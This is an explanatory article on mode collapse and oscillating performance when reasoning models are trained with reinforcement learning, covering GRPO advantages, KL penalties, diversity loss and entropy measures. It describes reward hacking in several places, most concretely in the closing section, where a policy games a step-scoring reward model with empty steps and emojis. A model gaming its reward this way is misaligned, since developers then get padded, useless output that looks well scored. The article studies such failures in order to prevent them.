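# Mode collapse and oscillating performance in the reinforcement learning of reasoning models

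## How reasoning models are trained with rewards, and what collapse and oscillation mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers first train it to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

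During reinforcement learning, a model may end up with a narrow set of outputs, such as the same sentence over and over, answers with hardly any reasoning, or one answer to every question. Researchers call this mode collapse. In other runs, performance climbs and then falls back, or swings up and down. Badly designed rewards cause many of these failures, though a model can lose variety under a correct reward too.

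### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, known in reinforcement learning as the policy.

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The policy writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Because the software draws tokens at random, the rollouts in a group differ, and the method depends on those differences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, or 512 rollouts per step.

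In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each response, for example by comparing the final answer with a reference or running code against tests. When no program can check the intended goal, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses or individual reasoning steps as a proxy for that goal. DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the developers intended.

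A reward alone does not settle whether to make a response more likely. Half marks on a problem that the policy nearly always fails are good news; on a problem it nearly always solves, they are a bad sign. Older methods trained another network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network and takes the group's own average as the standard of comparison. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

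Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one less likely. All members of the group answer the same question, so, as Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, points out, the comparison cancels the question's difficulty.

Suppose the policy answers one problem four times and the checker awards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages then come out at ±0.866, with the same signs and proportions.)

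To update the policy, the software divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated it, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and adjusts the model's weights to increase the product. When there is a single reward at the end, every token in a response has the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the steps that solved the problem.

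The clip stops a token from contributing to the update once its ratio has moved by more than about 20% in the direction of the push. Qiying Yu and colleagues observe in *DAPO* (2025) that this restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while for a token at 90% the limit is above 100% and has no effect. The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a length bias, which favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

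Many implementations add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. GRPO computes this penalty for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient that scales the penalty was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

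The penalty has a clear purpose when a reward model scores the responses, because a reward model is accurate only for responses that resemble its training examples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker removes this concern, and drops the penalty. *DAPO* also drops it, arguing that a policy learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. Both arguments depend on the reward staying reliable under stronger optimization, and in most of the cases below it does not.

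After the update, the changed policy generates the next batch of rollouts, so it produces its own training data. A behavior that received slightly more reward than the alternatives appears in more rollouts at the next step, where it can receive reward again. If a behavior has disappeared from the rollouts, it receives no reward, however good it was.

### Groups with equal or nearly equal rewards

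Since the advantage depends only on comparisons inside a group, very different groups can produce the same update.

| Rewards of four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | All zero |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | All zero |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

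If all four responses receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this is true even when every response is wrong. The policy therefore learns as little from problems far beyond its ability as from problems it has mastered.

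The fourth row shows the opposite problem. A reward gap of 0.01 yields the same advantages as the gap between right and wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves more generally that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the advantages are 2.47 for the eighth and −0.35 for each of the others, the same as if one response had been right and seven wrong.

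Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) call this low-variance amplification in *MDP-GRPO*. They also describe mean-centering blindness, which the last two rows of the table show. A group of fairly good responses and a group of poor ones get identical advantages because subtracting the mean removes the absolute level of reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences in reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that this helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. A checker that awards only 0 or 1 cannot produce a gap of 0.01, but a reward model, a length term or a sum of several rewards can, and most of the later cases use rewards of these kinds. Some variants of GRPO change this part of the formula. Dr. GRPO, the method of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*,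 omits the division, while *DAPO* keeps it but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

### Four kinds of collapse

"Mode collapse" covers four conditions that look quite different in the outputs.

In diversity collapse, the policy keeps few distinct ways of solving a problem, though its answers may still be correct. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) measures this by sorting the valid correct solutions to a problem by strategy and computing an effective number of strategies. Four strategies used equally count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the solutions and the other three for 1% each, the number is about 1.2. Under this definition, a policy has collapsed when valid strategies have dropped out of use. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones counts as learning, and wording the same strategy more uniformly only standardises style.

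In repetition collapse, the text of a response or an agent's sequence of actions repeats without adding anything. In length collapse, responses shrink until the reasoning is too short to solve the problem. Shorter responses that still solve it are an improvement. In answer collapse, the policy gives the same answer to different problems, whatever reasoning it writes before it.

The table describes one invented training run of 1,000 steps for each.

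| Kind | Reward | Accuracy on unseen problems | Most telling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity collapse | Rises from 0.40 to 0.60, then flat | Rises from 38% to 55%, then flat | Effective number of strategies falls from 4 to 1.2 |
| Repetition collapse | Rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.95 | Rises from 38% to 45% by step 300, then falls to 10% | Share of responses that repeat a long passage rises from 1% to 80% |
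| Length collapse | Rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | Stays at 38% until step 300, then falls to 12% | Mean length falls from 900 tokens to 40 |
| Answer collapse | Rises from 0.40 to nearly 1 | Falls from 38% to 3% | Share of problems that receive the commonest answer rises from 4% to 98% |

For the first 300 steps of the length run, the policy trims padding, reward rises and accuracy holds. The damage starts when no padding is left and the pressure to shorten responses begins to remove reasoning. The remaining 3% accuracy in the last row comes from problems whose correct answer happens to be the one the policy always gives, so it isn't a sign of skill either.

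### Rise and fall, and oscillation

A collapse is a condition of the outputs. Two other terms describe how a run changes over time, and either pattern can occur with any of the four collapses.

Rise and fall means that true performance improves, then declines without recovering. In an invented example, accuracy on unseen problems rises from 30% to 52% by step 400, falls to 25% by step 1,000 and stays there. Stopping at step 400 would have preserved the 52% accuracy, but only someone tracking accuracy on unseen problems would have known to stop then.

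Oscillation means that performance, response length or entropy (a measure of spread, explained below) repeatedly reverses direction. In a hypothetical run, accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, drops to 35%, recovers to 49%, drops to 33% and climbs to 51%, with each swing taking about 200 steps. A fall in the curve counts as oscillation only if the curve recovers and then falls again.

This standard is strict for practical reasons. On a test of 30 problems, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so a jagged line may be due to chance alone. Measuring too rarely can hide real oscillation. A team that tests its model every 400 steps would measure the run above at nearly the same point in each cycle and could report it as stable.

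### What the usual measurements reveal

The reward on the training problems shows whether the policy is getting better at earning reward. It cannot reveal reward hacking, because it rises whether the policy solves more problems or exploits flaws in the reward. Even with a reliable checker, it is a weak measure of general skill. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often correlates little with accuracy on validation problems, a sign that the policy has overfitted to the training set.

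Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training, is a much closer measure of the goal. It still does not detect lost variety, as the first row of the table shows, and it measures only what the checker examines. A correct final answer can come from faulty steps or a lucky guess.

Response length is easy to record, and a sudden change in it is often an early warning. Length alone does not show whether a long response is careful or padded, or whether a short one is concise or missing reasoning. A decline is not always bad, either. In the runs behind *DAPO*, length stagnated or fell for considerable periods, and the team judged the health of a run by length together with validation accuracy. A repetition rate, such as the share of responses in which some long string of words recurs, can distinguish loops from real work. But it detects only literal copying, so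 it misses a policy that restates one point in different words and may flag a proof that legitimately repeats an expression over ten lines.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. At one position in the text, it is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. With two equally likely tokens, it is 0.69; with one token at 99% and the other at 1%, it is 0.06. Training software usually reports the average over all positions. When that average falls very low, researchers call this entropy collapse. The term describes token probabilities, and entropy collapse need not occur together with any of the four collapses above.

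*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) finds that entropy closely tracks the diversity of responses but is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. Yu, Li and Wu explain that average entropy can be misleading because it combines successful responses with failed ones, and differences in strategy with differences in wording. Entropy may fall because errors have disappeared or because good alternatives have disappeared.

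High entropy does not guarantee healthy training, since *DAPO* associates excessive entropy with gibberish and repetition. A policy stuck in a tight loop, however, would be nearly certain of each next token and would lower the average entropy. Entropy also measures the spread for each prompt separately, so it can miss answer collapse if the wording stays varied. Detecting answer collapse requires comparing the answers to different problems.

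The last measure, pass@k, is the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled responses. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a policy with p = 5% has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 tries.

Suppose one policy solves each of ten test problems half the time, while another always solves six and never solves the other four. The second policy has higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but its pass@64 is also 60%, while the first policy's is practically 100%. Rising accuracy with falling pass@64 therefore suggests that a policy has become more reliable on some problems and can no longer solve others. Pass@64 is a poor measure of how many strategies a policy has, since one reliable strategy per problem is enough for a perfect score. Guessing also inflates pass@64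 when few answers are possible. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guesses would reach nearly 100%.

### Three ways in which a reward can be badly balanced

A reward can measure a proxy that diverges from the goal during training. Suppose a team notices that correct solutions in its data tend to be long, and rewards length. The policy can then earn reward by writing long text that solves nothing, so length no longer indicates correctness. A reward model is a less obvious proxy with the same weakness. Reducing the weight on such a term may delay the damage, but fixing the problem requires changing what the term measures or when it applies.

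A reward can also fail because its terms are weighted wrongly, even when each term measures something the developers want. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for every token, and the model can write either a 1,500-token solution that is always correct or a ten-token guess that is correct one time in ten. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the average reward is 0.85 for the solution and 0.099 for the guess. With a penalty of 0.001, it is −0.5 for the solution and 0.09 for the guess. The two average rewards are equal at a penalty of about 0.0006, and above that, training will move the policy towards guessing.

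Reward weights that look right on paper can also have a different effect in training because of scale, difficulty or normalization. Scale is the simplest case. If a reward adds a style score from 0 to 10 and a correctness score of 0 or 1 with equal weight, a wrong answer in good style can score much higher than a right one in poor style.

It is harder to spot when one reward dominates because the other is too difficult to earn. *DeepSeek-R1* adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. A much weaker policy trained on the same sum might get the format right half the time and the answer almost never. In nearly every group, the accuracy reward would then be zero for every response, and all the advantages would come from format.

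Cutting the format weight to 0.01 doesn't change the advantages in groups where only the format reward varies. Rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0 still give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The weight affects the advantages only in groups where both reward terms vary.

Normalization can also erase a difference that the developers intended. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. They therefore propose normalizing each reward separately before adding them up.

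## Loss of diversity when the reward is correct

A policy can lose diversity even when its reward is correct. Suppose a checker always awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the policy may still solve each problem in fewer ways than before, even though the reward has no proxy to exploit and no weights to set badly. A flawed reward does further damage, so it helps to know how much narrowing happens without one.

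### How one correct method crowds out another

A policy might solve a problem by algebra 40% of the time, solve it by geometry 20% of the time, and get it wrong the other 40%. Researchers call a cluster of similar solutions a mode, so this policy has two correct modes. For simplicity, we can treat algebra, geometry and error as single responses, each with a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

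Sampling a response with a positive advantage raises its logit and lowers the others. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the logit of response i changes at the rate

pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the response's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the policy's mean reward. Here the mean reward is 0.6. The logit for algebra rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the logit for geometry rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the logit for error falls by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both methods earn the same reward, but algebra gains twice as much because the policy samples it twice as often. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, multiplies all three changes by the same factor, which affects the speed of the drift and leaves its direction alone.

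Applying the rule continuously gives the following path. The last column is the effective number of correct strategies, the measure introduced above.

| Wrong | Algebra | Geometry | Algebra : geometry | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 : 1 | 1.89 |
| 21% | 56% | 23% | 2.5 : 1 | 1.82 |
| 8% | 72% | 20% | 3.5 : 1 | 1.70 |
| 2% | 84% | 14% | 6 : 1 | 1.51 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8 : 1 | 1.42 |

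The probability of geometry rises a little at first, because it gains some of the probability that errors lose. Once errors are rare, the probability of algebra can rise only if that of geometry falls. The updates to both methods are proportional to the error rate, so the drift toward algebra slows as errors vanish. In practice it stops when every response in every group is correct and all the advantages are zero, but nothing in the update rule reverses it.

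A real policy is more complicated because a response consists of hundreds of tokens whose probabilities all depend on the same weights. Training on algebra might help or hurt geometry in ways that three separate logits cannot represent.

### Sampling noise, and modes that don't come back

If algebra and geometry both started at 30%, the rule would, on average, raise their logits equally and keep them tied. But a single group of eight might contain five algebra solutions, two geometry solutions and one error, and algebra would then receive two and a half times geometry's total push. The policy would be more likely to sample algebra at the next step.

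In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated this loss of diversity with a policy that chooses among 300 states, each standing for a complete response. Two correct modes contain 20 states each, with a starting logit of 7, and the other 260 states are wrong and start at 2. The two modes therefore start with about 96% of the probability, split evenly. At each step the program samples a group of responses, gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and applies a GRPO-style update. The simulation was run 50 times at each of three group sizes (8, 16 and 32). The probabilities of the two modes diverged, even though the modes had the same size, starting probability and reward. The imbalance was generally worse in smaller groups, and it would not arise with infinitely large ones.

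Li and colleagues ran another 900 trials to test whether a lost mode returns. They varied the size of one mode (20, 10 or 5 states), the group size and the KL coefficient (0.01 or 0.05). They counted a mode as under-sampled once a group contained, on average, less than one response from it, which means a probability below 12.5% for groups of eight and below about 3% for groups of 32. In 832 runs (92.4%), a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above the threshold within the next 200 updates, and the typical mode's probability fell quickly towards zero.

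These recovery rates may be too low for language models. In the simulation, every response has its own logit, so a mode can earn reward only when the policy samples it. A language model that stops using geometry on one problem may still earn reward for using it on others.

The same team also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 7,500 competition problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 52.7% while pass@8 fell from 77.6% to 75.5%. Averaged over six benchmarks, however, pass@8 rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.4%.

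Their remedy, Targeted Adaptive Replay, samples 128 solutions per problem from the original model before training and stores a few correct ones that differ from each other. During training, the policy imitates a stored solution only if that solution has become less likely than it was under the original model. Average pass@8 rose to 46.9%, and accuracy was almost the same as under GRPO (24.9% against 24.8%). Methods that try to increase diversity using only the policy's current rollouts gave inconsistent results. One of them, R1-Zero-Div, ended with 5.3% accuracy on the 0.5B model but slightly beat GRPO on a model three times as large.

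### What a KL penalty preserves

A binary reward does not specify which correct solutions the policy should use. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a policy earns the maximum reward of 1 whether it always uses algebra or splits its solutions between algebra and geometry in any proportion. Infinitely many policies are therefore optimal, and the objective scores them all equally unless a further term is added.

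A KL penalty with coefficient β singles one out. The best possible policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

a(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where a(y) is the response's probability under the reference model. Every correct response has the same reward, so the formula multiplies all of them by the same factor. Algebra and geometry keep their original ratio of 2 to 1 whatever the value of β, which determines only how many errors remain. As β approaches zero the errors disappear, leaving what Dymetman calls the filtered model: the original model with its wrong answers removed. In the example that means 67% algebra and 33% geometry, a much better outcome than the 8 to 1 in the table.

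GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the original model almost never gives a particular correct answer, the optimal policy almost never gives it either, and lowering β does not help. They call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and by that standard the optimum is often narrow. Li and colleagues take the unchanged ratio as proof that the objective has no bias against any mode, and therefore attribute the loss of diversity to sampling. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over whether to compare the trained policy with an even spread of correct answers or with the model it started from.

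The KL penalty's protection also depends on responses having exactly equal rewards. When two responses have different rewards, the formula multiplies the original ratio of their probabilities by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, a common setting, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³ in favor of the better response. A small bonus for style or length would therefore be enough to eliminate a correct method that does not earn it.

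In their experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the full reward. Across several KL coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Sampling noise of the kind that Li and colleagues simulated can explain the runs that settled on 2, but the formula cannot, because the optimal policy never reverses the original model's preference.

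GX-Chen and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It finds the correct response in the batch with the highest probability under the original model, then gives every other correct response a bonus of β times the difference in log-probability. With β at 0.01, geometry would receive 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, just enough to make it as likely as algebra at the optimum. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with this bonus produced both answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

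### Why a weak penalty can still favour a narrow policy

The formula describes the best policy of any kind, and a given language model may be unable to represent it. Dymetman argues that a small β then becomes dangerous. Comparing two policies, the objective prefers the narrow one if

(its extra accuracy) > β × (its extra KL distance from the original model)

Suppose a narrow policy is 99% correct at a KL distance of 3, and a broad one is 95% correct at a distance of 1. The narrow policy has the higher KL-penalised reward whenever the penalty coefficient β is below 0.02. Narrow policies also tend to be more accurate, because memorising one correct solution is easier than reproducing every correct solution in its original proportion, which requires the right probability at each point where solutions diverge.

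Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy sees only the previous token when it chooses the next one, so it can't see the first token when it chooses the third. Copying the previous token each time guarantees a match. With β at 0.2, the optimised policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that contain two different tokens. The same limited policy could have come much closer to that distribution, but with many more errors.

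The example is tiny, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. Another result suggests that a policy's limited ability to represent the filtered model isn't the only cause of collapse. A policy that could represent it exactly still collapsed at small β when training started from the original model, because the early pressure for correctness pushed it towards a single answer. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

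Dymetman appears to disagree with GX-Chen and colleagues about forward KL, the version of the divergence with a reputation for covering all modes, because they apply it differently. GX-Chen and colleagues use it as a penalty for leaving the original model and find that it narrows the policy much as the usual version does. Dymetman recommends making the filtered model the target, so that missing any correct answer greatly increases the training loss. This requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to it, which are hard to get for problems that the original model seldom solves.

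### The claim that expected reward itself is to blame

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the collapse to maximising average reward. Their central equation is the two-mode rule written for a ratio: the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and A is its reward minus the mean reward. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so common outcomes become more common. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, and that exploration, entropy bonuses and KL penalties can only delay it.

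The equation is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. The argument for exponential growth requires a persistent advantage, and under a binary reward the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as the error rate falls. A KL penalty also changes the objective so that the optimum retains both methods. Once the ratio of geometry to algebra falls below its original value, the penalty pushes it back up.

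Their view is still partly right, because for a softmax policy the gradient from the KL penalty is also multiplied by the response's probability, so it is weakest for the rare methods that most need it. This fits the simulation by Li and colleagues, in which neither KL coefficient reliably brought a lost mode back. The optimum may contain both methods, but training may take impractically long to reach it.

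Sinha and colleagues cancel the multiplier by dividing each reward by the share of the group with the same outcome. In a group of ten with four algebra solutions, two geometry solutions and four errors, each algebra solution would earn 1/0.4 = 2.5 and each geometry solution 1/0.2 = 5. The group mean is 2, so each algebra solution is 0.5 above it and each geometry solution is 3 above it. In total, geometry gets three times the push that algebra gets, and the two settle at equal shares.

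On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one region. The modified version covered all four and reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method is harder to apply to ordinary mathematics problems because it has to detect when two responses have different outcomes, and all correct solutions to a problem with one right answer share the same final answer. Preserving both algebraic and geometric solutions would require a program that can tell them apart.

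### Tokens with positive advantage

Similar arithmetic applies to individual tokens. When the policy samples a token and the response has a positive advantage, the update raises that token's probability and lowers those of all the alternatives at that position. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so rewarding them concentrates the probabilities further. When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability of the sampled token, usually a likely one, and spreads probability to the others. Jin and colleagues therefore attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

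They checked this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training on only positive or only negative advantages, and compared the results with those of several remedies. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
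| Only advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Training only on non-negative advantages doubled the model's accuracy but slightly lowered its pass@64. Penalizing only errors produced nearly the same accuracy and a much higher pass@64. Reusing each batch for four updates instead of one raised accuracy by less than a point and lowered pass@64 by three points. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either raises the average pass@64 by 0.7 points, and the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

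Clip-Higher raises the upper clip limit from 20% to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. Clip-Cov skips updates for the tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly. Jin and colleagues' reweighting method reduces the weight of positive advantages when entropy falls below a target of 0.2 and increases it when entropy rises above the target. All three methods prevented the collapse in entropy, but their accuracy was within about a point of plain GRPO's.

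Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and that the gap in confidence between them narrowed. After training, the model's probabilities would therefore be less useful for spotting likely mistakes.

### Narrow training data

Entropy also fell further when Jin and colleagues trained on fewer or more similar problems. If a problem is so easy that the policy solves it 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no error, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lack of training signal drives policies into mode collapse.

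Liang and colleagues' results look more like stalled learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on the MATH dataset, where it already solved 82.5% of test problems on a single attempt. Under GRPO its entropy stayed at roughly 0.20 to 0.25 rather than falling towards zero. Pass@16 on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, so the policy hadn't lost coverage. But it could have improved much more. When they generated half of each group by choosing evenly among the policy's most likely next tokens, excluding any below a minimum probability, pass@16 on AIME 2025 reached 71.9% and accuracy reached 41.7%, against 26.6% for GRPO. On easy problems the method helps only when some of the unusual rollouts fail.

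Training with a single prompt format may also narrow a policy. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained models on a fixed set of 8,500 mathematics problems and saw GRPO and DAPO runs overfit and collapse. Mixing 13 or more prompt templates, each with its own format reward, delayed the collapse substantially. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method reached an average accuracy of 45.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for DAPO and 42.6% for GRPO. *PrAg-PO*, like *DAPO*, omits the KL penalty, so the penalty cannot account for the delay. These runs are a less clean test than the others because they rewarded format as well as correct answers. Without the format rewards, the models ignored the instructions and collapsed early even with mixed templates.

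### When narrowing is harmless

A policy that stops making mistakes necessarily becomes more predictable. In the algebra example, the entropy over the three outcomes starts at 1.05. Removing the errors while keeping the 2 to 1 ratio between the two correct methods would lower it to 0.64 without losing anything of value. Only a fall below 0.64 would mean that a correct method was disappearing.

Yu and colleagues, who devised the effective number of strategies, make this case with an exact identity. For a policy that answers correctly with probability p, the total entropy over complete responses equals

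h(p) + p · H(correct) + (1 − p) · H(wrong)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and the two H terms measure the variety within correct and wrong responses. Total entropy can fall because any of the three parts falls. Token entropy behaves in a similar way. In all 12 trained models that they compared, it was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, so making fewer errors tends to lower the average by itself.

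Their training runs covered six methods and two model sizes, with one random seed each. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its two models finished with 61.0% and 71.0% accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Clip-Cov gave the smaller model its best average accuracy, but the larger model's MATH500 accuracy under Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses ran to the maximum length and almost never reached a final answer. Nearly every group of responses to the same problem was then entirely wrong, which left little training signal for recovery. Neither high nor low entropy reliably identified the better policies, and in some agents entropy appears normal even though the reasoning has settled into a fixed pattern.

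Yu and colleagues propose a stricter test for harmful collapse. Researchers measure the effective number of strategies on a fixed set of problems before and after training, then divide the second number by the first. In the algebra example, a fall from 1.89 to 1.42 means the policy kept 75% of its variety. The loss counts as harmful only if the policy also solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each, or does worse on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

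Every trained model that Yu and colleagues could assess had lost some of its variety in correct strategies, even by their stricter definition. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but Yu and colleagues describe that link as exploratory.

Jin and colleagues' results show why the second condition needs checking on each benchmark. GRPO with four updates per batch raised average pass@64, as the table shows. But on MATH500, pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8%, a net loss of 24 solvable problems, even though accuracy rose from 43.8% to 72.1%. Pass@64 also fell from 80.5% to 70.4% on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test not represented in the training data. Jin and colleagues did not sort the solutions by strategy, so it is unknown whether a loss of strategies caused these declines.

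## Learned graders that give high scores to repetition

The policies in the previous section lost variety, but most became more accurate. When the reward comes from a trained model instead of a reliable checker, the policy's output can degenerate into repetition. Developers accept that risk because a checker needs a reference answer for every problem, and because a single reward at the end of a long solution doesn't identify which step went wrong.

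A process reward model scores each reasoning step, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response. Developers train a process reward model on solutions with a label for each step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged whether each step was correct. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used automatic labels. A language model wrote eight continuations from each partial solution, and the last step of the partial solution counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

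Labels of this kind measure whether a step is correct, not whether the solution needs it. A correct line is still correct when the policy repeats it, and the repeat doesn't stop a continuation from reaching the answer.

### Why adding up step scores pays for padding

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the return, which is the sum of all the rewards for a response. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, every additional step increases the sum. A response with four useful steps scored at 0.95 each has a return of 3.8, while one with ten empty steps scored at 0.8 each has a return of 8. Training therefore favors the empty response, even though the grader scored each useful step higher.

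An extra reward for the right answer may not be enough to reverse this. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, so the four useful steps with a right answer score 8.8, while twelve empty steps with no answer score 9.6. A response that solves the problem and then adds empty steps could score even higher, but once it contains a hundred rewarded steps, correctness accounts for only a small part of the return.

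Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with several combinations of rewards and tested it on MATH. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
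| Correct answer + normalized step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Correct answer + step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + step scores with both | 31.4% |

When step scores were summed, responses grew longer and broke up into many short steps. One response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which did no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

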